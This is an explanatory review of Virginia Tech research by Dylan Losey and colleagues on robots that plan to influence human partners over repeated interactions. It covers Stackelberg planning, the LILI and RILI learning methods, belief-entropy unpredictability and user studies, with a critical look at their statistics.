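# Dylan Losey's Virginia Tech research on robots that influence and adapt to people over repeated interactions

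## What it means for a robot to influence a person, and why the effect fades

Part of the field of human-robot interaction deals with how people change what they do when a robot moves. A driver slows down when an autonomous car moves into the lane ahead, and someone taking a cup from a robot arm grips it differently depending on how the arm has turned the cup. Dylan Losey and his colleagues at Virginia Tech study robots that plan for such changes, and how the effect changes when the same person interacts with the same robot repeatedly.

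Losey is an associate professor of mechanical engineering. According to Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey named John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow* (2026), he earned his doctorate at Rice University and joined Virginia Tech in 2020. He directs the Collaborative Robotics Lab, whose stated goal is robots that "understand — and are understood by — their human partners". Two of the lab's doctoral students, Shahabedin Sagheb and Sagar Parekh, led much of the work on influence. Both left in 2026, Sagheb for Boeing and Parekh for Fujitsu, according to the lab's *People* page. The lab's main outside collaborators are Katherine Driggs-Campbell and Ye-Ji Mun at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Andrea Bajcsy, who was at Berkeley for the first of the group's two main papers and at Carnegie Mellon for the second.

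### Two definitions of influence

The first of those papers, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), went to ICRA, a large robotics conference, in 2023. It defines a robot's actions as influential if they belong to the robot's optimal policy and lead people nearby to behave differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the robot has observed. It is optimal if no other rule earns more reward, the numerical score the designers set the robot to maximise.

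*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by comparing policies. A new robot policy is influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's initial policy and if the person, when interacting with it, follows a policy different from their baseline, which is how they would otherwise act. In the paper's running example, a robot car's objective is to keep a human driver to a safe speed. The car at first plans to stay in the right lane while the human speeds along the left. It then merges into the left lane, the human switches to defensive driving, and the car's reward goes up.

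The newer definition is stricter because it requires the robot to do better than it would have otherwise, whereas the 2022 definition required only that an optimal robot change someone's behaviour. It is also looser in one respect, since a mediocre policy can qualify if it beats the initial one. Requiring a gain excludes incidental changes in behaviour. Other researchers measure a robot's influence by how far people deviate from their normal behaviour, or by whether they act differently once the robot is gone. Sagheb and colleagues object that not every deviation is meaningful. For example, a pedestrian who glances up at a passing delivery robot has changed behaviour without benefiting the robot.

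The formal conditions require the robot's reward to rise and the person to depart from their baseline, but they do not require the person's change to cause the increase in reward. Suppose a delivery robot switches from a slow route to a fast one, and a worker on the new route starts walking on the other side of the corridor, which makes no difference to the robot. The new policy meets both conditions, although the worker's change did not increase the robot's reward. Elsewhere in the paper, Sagheb and colleagues say that the robot must alter the person's strategy in ways that increase its own reward, and their argument depends on this causal requirement.

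Both papers also leave out influence through appearance. A robot's apparent gender, posture or face can make people more willing to cooperate, which Sagheb and colleagues (2025) call "influence by design". They study "influence by action", in which a robot influences people through how it moves. They also require that each side's reward depend on what the other does. This excludes a robot vacuuming an empty house, as well as any robot whose reward doesn't depend on people's actions, since it would have no reason to influence them.

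Neither definition depends on whether the person is better off. The robot arm that turns a cup to give someone a steadier grip counts as influential, and so does the car that makes someone late home. The 2025 paper mentions the need for "positive long-term influence on humans", but neither of its two conditions includes the person's reward, and it describes influence as robots raising their performance "while manipulating the human's behavior". The definitions don't settle whether a given case of influence is legitimate.

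### The Stackelberg game

The usual method for finding influential actions goes back to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Autonomous cars had traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and then kept out of the way, which made their driving defensive and rather opaque. Sadigh and colleagues had the car account for its own effect on the driver. They modelled the driver as planning optimally for a reward, which they estimated from observed behaviour. The optimisation produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed: the car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first.

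Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg: one player moves first, expecting the other to give the best reply. Write $u_R$ for the robot's planned actions over one interaction (one complete run of the task, such as one crossing of an intersection), $u_H$ for the person's, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ for their total rewards. The robot then solves

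$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\; u_H^*(u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H).$$

The second expression is nested inside the first. For each plan it might adopt, the robot predicts how the person would respond if they were maximising $R_H$, and calculates its own reward given that response. It then picks the plan with the highest reward. The robot and the person actually move at the same time, as Sagheb and colleagues note, but the model treats them as taking turns for convenience.

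An example with invented numbers shows the logic and how it goes wrong. The person earns points for progress along the road and loses 100 for a crash. The robot's goal is to hold the person back, so it loses a point for every point the person earns for progress, and another 10 for a crash.

| What happens | Person's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps its lane, person drives on | 10 | −10 |
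| Robot merges, person brakes | 4 | −4 |
| Robot merges, person drives into it | 10 − 100 = −90 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Robot merges, person has already changed lanes | 9 | −9 |

At the start, the robot's model of the person contains only the first three rows. If the robot merges, the person can brake for a payoff of 4 or crash for a payoff of −90, so the model predicts braking. The robot therefore expects a payoff of −4 from merging, compared with −10 from keeping its lane, so it merges. The first few times, the person brakes as predicted.

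Then the person notices that the car always cuts in at the same place, and starts to change lanes before the car gets there. The person's progress is now 9 and the robot's score is −9. But the robot's model hasn't changed, so at the next interaction it again compares −4 with −10, merges, and scores −9.

By the 2025 definition, the robot is still influencing this driver, because the driver is doing something they would not otherwise do and the robot scores better than if it had kept its lane. But merging now gains the robot only one point, down from six. Merging is still the better of its two options, so the false forecast doesn't hurt that choice, but it does keep the robot from looking for a better manoeuvre. A planner that predicts a score of −4 has no reason to try a third option that would actually score −6.

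Sagheb and colleagues call a model of this kind static because it predicts the same response to the same robot action at the first meeting and at the twelfth. They also apply the term to some algorithms, including the lab's own RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), that let a person's strategy shift from one interaction to the next. In these algorithms the shift follows a fixed rule, which leaves no room for people to change how they react.

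The diagnosis is complicated because Sagheb and colleagues, in deriving the Stackelberg planner in 2025, assume that the person knows the actions the robot is about to take. Someone who knew this, and who thought of changing lanes, would do so at the first meeting. On that reading, the experienced driver is closer to the model than the newcomer, and the model's mistake comes early. The example avoids this by leaving the fourth row out of the robot's calculation, which fairly represents planners that search a limited set of responses or look only a short way ahead. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), for instance, the human driver responds at each moment only to the car's current action. Whether the error comes early or late, one fixed response cannot fit both a newcomer who brakes and an experienced driver who goes around. Neither of the Virginia Tech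 papers reports what the car's model predicted from one interaction to the next, so their data do not show when it went wrong.

Stackelberg planning is still in common use. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, found it in work on highways, merging, roundabouts and racing. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) computes the follower's best reply to each of the leader's candidate actions. If two replies are equally good for the follower, the controller assumes the follower will choose the one that is better for the leader.

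### Thirty-six drives with the same car

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether the effect fades over repeated interactions with real people. Participants shared a simulated road with a car that planned in this way, treating every interaction as a new game. Each participant met the car 12 times in each of three settings (a highway, an intersection and a roundabout), or 36 times in all. The 2025 paper reports the same experiment with some extra statistics, so the two accounts are one piece of evidence.

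The study had an online arm and an in-person arm. Online, 63 people signed up and 45 passed a check that they understood the instructions. They watched an animation of the start of each interaction, then chose from a menu whether to yield or to pass. In person, 12 people from the Virginia Tech community took part, and 10 answered the questions correctly and finished; their average age was about 25. These ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the study measured how far they got up the road in a fixed time. Everyone saw their score throughout.

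The car's reward at each moment was minus the speed of the human's vehicle, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. It had no destination and gained only by slowing the other driver. Its model of the human used a reward equal to the human's speed, less 100 for a collision and less 10 for being "on road". The sign of that last term appears to be reversed in both papers, since participants earned points for staying on the road. A misprint would not matter, but if the car planned with this term, its model implied that drivers preferred to leave the road, and its predictions were poor from the start for reasons unrelated to learning.

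Participants yielded less in the last interaction than in the first, as the table shows. The counts are reconstructed from the published Z values for the three settings. When the choice is yes or no, only one pair of counts reproduces each value.

| Setting | Online: switched to passing / switched to yielding | Online test | In-person test (distance travelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 / 0 of 45 | Z = −4.583, p < .001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
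| Intersection | 20 / 2 of 45 | Z = −3.838, p < .001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
| Roundabout | 8 / 4 of 45 | Z = −1.155, p = .248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |
| All three | 49 / 6 of 135 | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |

On the highway, 21 people who had yielded at first were passing by the end, and nobody changed in the other direction. Across the three settings, though, in 80 of the 135 comparisons the person made the same choice at the last meeting as at the first. Some of these people presumably passed the car both times, so there was no influence to lose. Sagheb and colleagues give this explanation for the online roundabout, where participants rarely yielded even at the beginning, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

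The pooled in-person result is less certain than it looks. Its 29 degrees of freedom come from treating thirty first-and-last pairs as independent, but ten drivers supplied three pairs each, one per setting. The separate tests for each setting are more reliable because they use only one pair per driver. Their results are in the same direction as the pooled one, though two of the three are modest.

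The drivers could simply have got better at driving, so Sagheb and colleagues had the in-person group practise without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores. The online group also helps address this concern, because picking "pass" from a menu takes no driving skill. But choosing to pass after watching an animation is very different from doing it with a car closing in, and online participants could learn from their scores that passing scores well without learning anything about how this particular car behaves.

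Practice on an empty road also doesn't teach drivers how to get around another vehicle. This may matter at the roundabout, which produced the strongest in-person result even though online participants hardly changed their choices there. If people felt entitled to go first at the roundabout and seldom yielded, a driver's extra distance by the twelfth attempt may reflect smoother handling in traffic as much as any fading of the car's influence.

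A comparison group would have settled much of this. If some participants had driven 36 times alongside a car that was not programmed to slow them, their improvement would show how much comes from familiarity with traffic, and the rest could be attributed to influence. This group would also have provided the baseline behaviour that the 2025 definition requires and the study does not report. The experiment measures a decline in yielding, and a decline in influence is the most likely explanation, at least on the highway and at the intersection, where the online arm rules out steering skill.

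The effect may have been larger than it looks, because participants met the settings in random order. If the 12 interactions in each setting came as a block, then for most people the "first" encounter at a given setting was their thirteenth or twenty-fifth with the car, and they had already begun to learn how it behaved.

An older experiment from Brown University does have two groups. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had online participants cross a one-lane bridge 20 times against a virtual self-driving car. Pay fell by a cent for every two seconds a crossing took. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way, but in the control group (18 people) the self-driving car would reverse off the bridge to avoid a collision. Most participants discovered this within a few rounds ("I used it to my advantage," one wrote)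 and then forced the car back at nearly every opportunity.

The other 37 participants met a car that was just as polite until a participant pushed it off the bridge. In the next round, it took the bridge and crossed slowly, so that the participant could earn no more than two cents. It then went back to being polite if the participant had behaved. Most participants who tried bullying this car stopped after a few rounds. Both groups had the same controls and the same number of crossings, so growing skill cannot explain the difference between them. The retaliating car also sounded its horn throughout the punishment round, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the horn's effect from the policy's.

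In the control group, people learned the cautious car's fixed habit within a few rounds and exploited it, while the car that responded to what the person had done in the previous round held its ground. Sagheb and colleagues propose this kind of learning as the reason their own participants stopped yielding. The experiment does not repeat their driving study, though, because the cautious car was not designed to influence people as the Virginia Tech researchers use the term.

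## Learning how a person's choices change between interactions

If a human driver has learned to go around a robot car, the car needs to predict what that driver will try next time. Losey and his co-authors have treated this as a learning problem, in which the robot uses its record of many interactions with people to learn how a person's choice in one interaction leads to their choice in the next.

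### LILI and its single reaction rule

Losey developed the first version, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), with a group at Stanford. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person follows one strategy, written $z$, during each interaction, such as taking a certain lane. Between interactions, a reaction rule turns the old strategy into a new one, depending on what the robot did. The robot can't observe the strategy or the rule, and has only a record of its own positions, actions and rewards. A neural network called an encoder compresses that record into a few numbers that represent the person's next strategy.

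Xie and colleagues tested LILI on air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the other arm had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of shots, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no model of the striker, blocked 44%. The blocking arm also earned a bonus for blocks on the left. With LILI, it got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time, compared with about a third when it planned for one shot at a time. The maximum possible was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

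The evidence from human players is much more limited. One expert player, who followed the same rule as the robot striker, took 40 recorded shots at each algorithm. SAC blocked 18, and a version of LILI that was not designed to influence later shots blocked 29. The full version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot imperfectly, and Xie and colleagues called it too brittle to play against humans. Pandemic restrictions on lab access kept them from running the larger user study they had planned.

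LILI's second weakness is that it assumes everyone reacts by the same rule, which practice against noisier opponents would not fix. If a robot picks up a green block, for example, a cooperative partner picks green next time and a competitive one avoids it. LILI has little basis for telling these partners apart because it predicts the next choice from the last interaction alone.

### How RILI infers a person's reaction rule

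In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) gave the robot a longer memory by having the encoder read the last four interactions together. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) then used separate networks for the strategy and the reaction rule. A game of hide-and-seek illustrates this later method. A person hides somewhere on a circle. The robot cannot see them, and at every timestep it loses points equal to its distance from them.

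The strategy encoder takes the robot's record of interaction $i$, written $\tau^i$, and outputs ten numbers, $z^i = \mathcal{E}_z(\tau^i)$. Nobody tells the robot where the person hid, so there is no correct answer to train these numbers against. RILI trains them against the rewards instead. A second network, the decoder $\mathcal{D}$, receives $z^i$ and the robot's path $\xi^i$ and tries to reconstruct the rewards $r^i$ that the robot collected. Training reduces the error

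$$\mathcal{L}_z = \big\| r^i - \mathcal{D}(\xi^i, \mathcal{E}_z(\tau^i)) \big\|.$$

The decoder can only succeed if $z^i$ contains information about where the person was. In hide-and-seek, each reward is a distance from a known point, and a few distances are enough to determine a location. The ten numbers in $z^i$ need not look like coordinates, so a designer could not read the hiding place directly from them.

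Another encoder then takes the last four strategies and outputs ten numbers, $p$, that represent the reaction rule. Someone who has moved a quarter turn clockwise three times in a row should get a different $p$ from someone who has jumped back and forth. But four strategies contain only three changes. If the robot ended inside the circle every time, the history contains no evidence of how this person reacts when the robot ends outside, so RILI has to rely on its experience with other partners.

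A predictor $g$ uses these to forecast the next strategy, $z^{i+1} = g(p, z^i, \tau^i)$. It has no correct answers to learn from either, so the decoder turns the forecast into expected rewards for interaction $i+1$, and training compares them with the rewards the robot receives. The rule encoder and the predictor also output a spread, $\sigma$, which is larger when their outputs are less certain.

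Finally, a policy chooses the robot's actions given its position, the predicted strategy, the rule and the spread. If the spread is large, the robot can hedge, for instance by reaching for the block this person has picked most often. SAC trains the policy to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, z^i)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state at timestep $t$, $H$ is the number of timesteps in an interaction, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later interactions count for less.

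### Why the robot learns to trap its opponent

The sum includes rewards from later interactions, which depend on what the other player does next, but it has no term for influence. In a simulated version of the circle game, the evader moves a step counterclockwise if the robot ends outside the circle and a step clockwise if it ends inside.

Suppose an evader moves around a circle of radius 1, and the robot starts each interaction halfway between the centre and the top. The evader is then 0.5 away when it is at the top and 1.5 away when it is at the bottom. A robot that always stops just inside the circle keeps the evader moving clockwise, so over many interactions its starting distance averages about 1.06. The robot could instead wait until the evader is near the top, then alternate between stopping short and running past. The evader would step forward, then back, and stay about 0.5 from the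 robot's starting point. The robot loses much less by deliberately missing by 0.1 than it gains by starting closer to the evader.

RILI found this alternation by itself. LILI had also found it in 2020, when the evader followed only one rule. But once Parekh and Losey trained the robots against four rules, LILI ended each interaction inside the circle and the evader kept moving around it.

The designers did not program the manoeuvre, but they encouraged it by giving the robot a starting point that made hiding places near the top worth more, just as the air hockey bonus favoured shots to the left. In the other simulations by Xie and colleagues, where every strategy was equally good for the robot, the full LILI did no better than the version without influence.

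Parekh and Losey also simulated overtaking a car and guessing which object a partner had in mind, with partners who switched reaction rules after 1% of interactions. RILI's rewards came close to those of a robot that could see the partner's strategy. LILI and a variant called SILI, which tries to keep the partner's strategy constant, did little better than SAC. RILI also did well against about 300 different evaders in a row, and again when it met the first five a second time with its learning switched off. Each of those evaders moved a fixed distance whatever the robot did, so the test could measure prediction but not influence. RILI did worse when partners changed rules after 20% of interactions. On a harder task with three objects to pick in order, it still fell short of the robot that could see the partner's strategy after 50,000 interactions.

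### A bound on performance with new people

Parekh and Losey also ask how well a robot that has trained with $N$ partners will do with others. They adapt a result from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on the ones it has seen. Scale the robot's cost, which is its negative reward, to run from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C_{\text{new}} \le C_{\text{seen}} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

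$C_{\text{seen}}$ is the average cost with the $N$ partners, and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost across the whole population. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the robot's learned estimates of $z$ and $p$ have moved from the standard bell curve it started with.

With a hypothetical KL of 5 and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is about 0.70 for 10 partners, 0.36 for 40, and 0.12 for 400. If the robot's average cost in training was 0.2, the bound is 0.90 with 10 partners, which rules out very little, and 0.56 with 40.

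The result assumes that the robot's weights stay frozen and that new partners come from the same population as the old ones. It applies to the average partner, so it may not hold for a particular person. The derivation also simplifies the policy by removing its randomness and its use of $\sigma$.

The theorem's KL term covers only the estimates of $z$ and $p$. The robot also trained its policy on the same $N$ partners, and the formula does not account for how closely that policy fits them. The theorem also assumes a fixed population, which may not hold when the robot influences people, since drivers who have met it many times may no longer react as the training group did.

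Parekh and Losey checked the bound by training RILI with 10, 20, 30 and 40 simulated partners, then testing it with 1,000 new ones. The measured cost stayed below the bound, which is reassuring. But the test was not very demanding, because even with a KL divergence of zero, the added term for 40 partners would be 0.26 at $\delta = 0.05$.

### Twenty-two people play tag

For the first of two user studies, Parekh and Losey turned the circle game into a virtual game of tag. Twenty-two people each played against both LILI and RILI, clicking on a screen to choose where to hide. They saw where the robot ended up after each round and could change tactics at any time. Each algorithm started with no experience of the game and learned over a combined 15,000 rounds, without a reset or any signal when the player changed.

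The robot caught the player if it ended the round within half a radius of them. RILI made 37% more catches than LILI. Over the last 1,000 rounds, RILI's players hid in the upper half of the circle, nearer the robot's starting point, significantly more often than LILI's did. Players who ignored the robot and moved at random would have hidden there about half the time.

This is the lab's most direct evidence that RILI can influence people who choose their own tactics, but it comes from very few players. If the 22 took roughly equal shares, each played about 680 rounds against each algorithm, so the last 1,000 rounds came from two people. The same test on 22 pairs cannot give a Z beyond about ±4.1, so the reported statistics (Z = −12.8 for catches and −6.16 for hiding places) must be based on rounds rather than players, even though consecutive rounds by one player are far from independent.

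In early trials of the game, everyone escaped by jumping to the opposite side of the circle, so Parekh and Losey limited each move to a quarter turn in either direction. This made tactics more varied, but it may also have made players easier to hold in one area, because they could no longer cross the circle in one move. The limit applied equally to both algorithms, so the comparison between them is fair.

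### Two experiments with towers

Eleven other people built towers alongside a Fetch robot arm. In each interaction, the person picked one of five coloured blocks, and then the robot picked one without seeing the person's choice. The robot received a higher reward the closer it reached to the person's block. The two algorithms, LILI and RILI, had already trained on 10,000 interactions with simulated partners, some of whom copied the robot's last choice, some avoided it, and some ignored it. Each person then did 30 interactions with each algorithm.

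LILI chose the middle block 86.7% of the time, although its partners chose it only 33.6% of the time. The middle is a safe guess for a robot that can't predict the person, because it is never very far from the right answer. RILI used the whole row, choosing the middle block in 24% of interactions, compared with 22% for its partners. It matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 people. The published test (Z = −3.93) must again treat interactions as independent, because 11 pairs cannot produce a value that large. A sign test that counts each person once gives p ≈ 0.01 for the 10-to-1 split, so RILI's advantage is still statistically significant.

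This experiment mainly demonstrated RILI's ability to predict people's choices. People chose before the robot in each interaction, and the experimenters had asked them to pick a pattern and keep to it throughout. The robot could still have influenced later choices. It earned a bonus when people took the block on their right, but Parekh and Losey report no test of whether RILI drew people towards that block.

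The clearest case of people adapting to the robot involved LILI, which nearly always took the middle block. Two participants liked to copy the robot's last choice, so they ended up taking the middle block too. RILI still matched more of their blocks.

An earlier experiment by Parekh and colleagues gave the robot more control over the outcome. A robot arm pushed four blocks different distances across a table, and the person stacked them into a tower. The robot's reward was highest for one stacking order, which participants weren't told. Eighteen people built 35 towers each, some with SILI and some with RILI-Transfer. The RILI-Transfer version keeps its trained policy fixed, relearns only the encoder and decoder for each new person, and repeats whichever stored movement it predicts will score best.

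RILI-Transfer earned significantly more over the last five towers. It spread the blocks out, which encouraged people to take the nearest one first, whereas SILI often left all four at similar distances and people then built more or less at random. The robot's actions changed what people built, but the experimenters had assigned each person a rule, such as building from the top down, because they expected everyone to build from the bottom up otherwise. The experiment shows that a robot can discover a rule and use it within 35 interactions, but it didn't test how long people keep to a rule of their own once a robot starts exploiting it.

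### Co-adaptation since RILI

Parekh and Losey describe RILI as a method for co-adaptation, in which a robot and a person each change in response to the other. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found that researchers sometimes use "co" to mean mutual and sometimes only collaborative. About 84% of the papers they reviewed involved two-way adaptation, but they had searched for terms such as "mutual adaptation". Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) searched more broadly in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* and found mutual adaptation in only 7 of 50 works. Just 11 of the 50 looked beyond a single episode, so even the tower study's 30 interactions are unusual.

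The game of tag counts as co-adaptation under the two-way definition. In the 11-person tower study, the robot mostly adapted to people who were trying to keep their behavior the same.

Newer methods get their training partners differently from RILI. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) argue that methods like LILI can in principle learn a partner's adaptation from data, but that nothing in their training particularly encourages them to learn that the partner is reacting to the robot. They therefore first train simulated partners to adapt to a set of fixed robots, then train the robot against those adaptive partners. Parekh and Losey instead wrote the reaction rules for RILI's simulated tower builders by hand. In a cooking game where two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking, 25 people had more success with NestRL than with the alternatives and found it more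 responsive. The method assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner, which Biswas and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also uses learned strategies but sorts them into types, and the agent updates its estimate of the partner's type during play. This suits a partner who changes plans mid-task, whereas RILI assumes the plan stays fixed until the interaction ends.

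People are good at learning how a partner's choices change between interactions. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), a study of a coordination game that compared humans with AI players, including language models, only the humans' success rate rose consistently with all five types of partner. A robot that relies on a person's present habits may therefore be dealing with someone who learns faster than it does.

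RILI can detect from a person's recent strategies that they have changed their reaction rule, but it has no model of why they changed. Parekh and Losey treat these changes as random from the robot's point of view. A robot that has trapped the same evader a hundred times therefore cannot predict that being trapped will make the evader change tactics, which is why Sagheb and colleagues later classed RILI with the static models. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, which Losey and Sagheb co-wrote, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of most methods based on hidden strategies. They add a second, slower variable for what the person has come to believe about the robot, so that the robot can plan for how its own behaviour affects that belief.

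## Keeping influence through unpredictability and a model of adaptation

If drivers stop yielding because they have learned what the car will do, one remedy is to make the car harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues tried this in 2022 with three changes to the Stackelberg planner. They extended this work in 2025 by having the robot forecast how its behaviour would change a person's reactions.

### Three ways to be less predictable

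The simplest change is to add random noise to the robot's actions at each timestep. The noise averages zero and is limited for safety, so it is unlikely to push the robot's reward below a chosen threshold, for example by causing a crash.

Another change gives the robot a bonus for varying its trajectories. Calculating the variety exactly would take too long during a drive, so the robot compares each new trajectory with the most similar one in its memory. The bonus grows with the distance between the two.

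The last change, belief entropy, targets what the person thinks the robot is trying to do. Sagheb and colleagues split the robot's reward into a task part, such as slowing the other driver, and a coordination part, such as avoiding collisions. The person is unsure about the coordination part and holds a belief $b^i$ about it at interaction $i$. They revise it according to

$$b^{i+1} \propto b^i \exp(R_R),$$

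so a possible motive becomes more credible if the robot's path would have scored well under it. The robot then maximises $R_R + \lambda \mathcal{H}(b^{i+1})$. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Shannon entropy of the person's belief, which measures their uncertainty, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer sets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person thinks the robot is equally likely to avoid collisions or not care about them. One path is worth 5.0 to the robot and scores 2.2 points more under the first motive than under the second. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, seeing the robot take this path makes the person 90% sure that it avoids collisions, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Another path is worth only 4.5 but scores the same under both motives, so the person stays at 50%, with 1 bit of uncertainty.

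With a weight of 2 per bit, the first path scores 5.0 + 0.94 = 5.94 and the second scores 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. The robot takes the second, giving up half a point of reward to make its behavior harder for the person to predict. With a weight below about 0.94, it would take the first.

The bonus is just as small when the person is 90% sure that the robot will *not* avoid a collision, although a driver who believed that would presumably get out of the way. The formula therefore rewards the robot for confusing people and gives it nothing extra for a reputation for toughness. In the Brown University bridge experiment, the retaliating car held its ground by following a rule that people could learn, so a robot does not always lose influence by being predictable.

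### Tests on simulated drivers

Sagheb and colleagues first tested the three changes on a simulated highway, with five kinds of driver and 100 interactions for each pairing. Two drivers imitated the participants in the first driving study, one copying their first four highway interactions and the other their last four. A third played the follower in a Stackelberg game. The fourth predicted that the car would repeat its average path from the last three interactions, and the fifth updated its beliefs using the formula above. The belief-entropy car held back all five drivers significantly more than the standard or noisy car did.

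The fifth driver suited the belief-entropy car because it learned by exactly the rule that the car's planner assumed. The result with the Stackelberg follower is harder to explain. That driver makes the best reply to the car's actions and carries no beliefs from one interaction to the next, so the car had no such beliefs to confuse. If the belief-entropy car slowed this driver too, some of the car's advantage must have come from the way it drove, perhaps because it blocked the road more.

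### Crossing paths with a drone

The researchers then tested belief entropy with 11 people and a drone. Participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, and the drone flew across their path. It earned reward for forward speed and lost 10 points for a collision. It backed up if someone insisted on going first, and the researchers used the time it spent reversing to measure failed influence. Each participant did 25 crossings with each controller, in balanced order.

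The standard drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between giving way only when the person was close and giving way while they were still farther off. It spent significantly less time reversing than the standard drone (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001).

The 327 degrees of freedom don't match the design, since 11 people with 25 crossings each give only 275 pairs. The test also treats each person's crossings as independent. Even so, the difference is probably real. In the worst case, each person's crossings would all have come out the same, leaving effectively 11 observations. Then t would be about 2.3, just above the 2.23 needed for significance.

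It is less clear that the difference measures influence. Changing the distance at which a drone yields may change how long it reverses, even if people walk as they did before. A drone that waits until someone is very close starts backing up later, and sometimes never needs to. Yielding early has the opposite effect, so the net result depends on the two distances and how often the drone used each. Testing one drone that always yielded at the short distance and another that always yielded at the long one would have separated the effect of distance from the effect of surprise. Participants also wore position trackers, and the time they spent slowing or stopping would have been a more direct measure of how much they yielded.

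The study also did not establish that the standard drone loses influence over time, which is the problem belief entropy was meant to solve. The standard drone reversed more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (t(10) = −1.45, p = .09). That p-value is one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about .18. The researchers had demonstrated the drone's behaviour beforehand to put people at ease, so participants may already have learned some of it before the test. Either way, the study provides evidence of a difference in average reversing time, but does not show that unpredictability prevented a decline in influence.

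### A robot that expects people to change

The belief-entropy robot follows a general rule that confusion helps. It has no forecast of when a person will start reacting differently, or why. Sagheb and colleagues supplied one in 2025 with a model in which three things change together: the physical state $s$ (where everyone is and how fast they are moving), the person's strategy $z$, and their reaction rule $\phi$. With $a_R$ and $a_H$ for the robot's and the person's actions, the model of the person is

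$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t),$$
$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t),$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t).$$

In the first line, a person acts based on the current situation and their strategy. For instance, a defensive driver brakes when the car merges. In the second, the person's strategy changes in response to the robot, according to the reaction rule. The third line is new and means that the robot's actions can also change the rule, so a driver who used to become defensive after a merge may start speeding up instead.

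The robot can measure $s$ but not $z$ or $\phi$. It assigns a probability to each possible value and revises these probabilities after seeing what the person does. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, taking into account both how they might change the person and what it might learn. A problem like this, with some variables visible and others hidden, is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP).

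The earlier merging example shows what the third line adds. Suppose the driver becomes aggressive once the car has merged in more than three of the last six interactions, a rule Sagheb and colleagues gave one of their simulated drivers. As before, when the car merges, it loses 4 points if the driver brakes and 9 if the driver goes around. The car can also make a milder manoeuvre that loses it 6 points and doesn't provoke the driver.

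Over 12 interactions, a static planner merges every time, with a predicted loss of 48 points. It loses 88, made up of 4 points in each of the first four interactions and 9 in each of the other eight. A planner whose model includes the rule can alternate between merging and the milder manoeuvre. It then merges at most three times in any six interactions, so the driver never turns aggressive and the total loss is 60 points.

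### Older methods as special cases

Sagheb and colleagues call the framework unified because they can derive earlier methods from it by removing parts. To get the Stackelberg planner, they drop $\phi$ and assume that the person knows the robot's coming actions, so $z$ is the robot's plan. The robot already has its own plan, so nothing is hidden from it and the problem reduces to the usual nested calculation.

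Methods that learn a hidden strategy, such as LILI and RILI, keep $z$ but hold the reaction rule constant, $\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t$. They also have the robot assume that it will learn the hidden values at the next timestep. The robot therefore has no reason to act to discover them, and the problem splits into two easier ones. The robot first makes its best guess at $z$ and $\phi$, then plans as if the guess were correct.

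RILI can track changes in a person's reaction rule, so it doesn't strictly assume a constant rule, but it treats those changes as random. In Parekh and Losey's formulation, the next strategy is $z^{i+1} = f_p(z^i, \tau^i)$, where $p$ labels a rule drawn from a population. The robot's behaviour, which is part of its record $\tau^i$, affects the strategy but not $p$. Parekh and colleagues treat a partner who changes their rule as equivalent, from the robot's point of view, to a new partner with a different rule.

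In the 2025 model, by contrast, $a_R$ is an input to $g_l$, so the robot can predict that a fourth merge would make a driver aggressive, and it can then decide not to merge.

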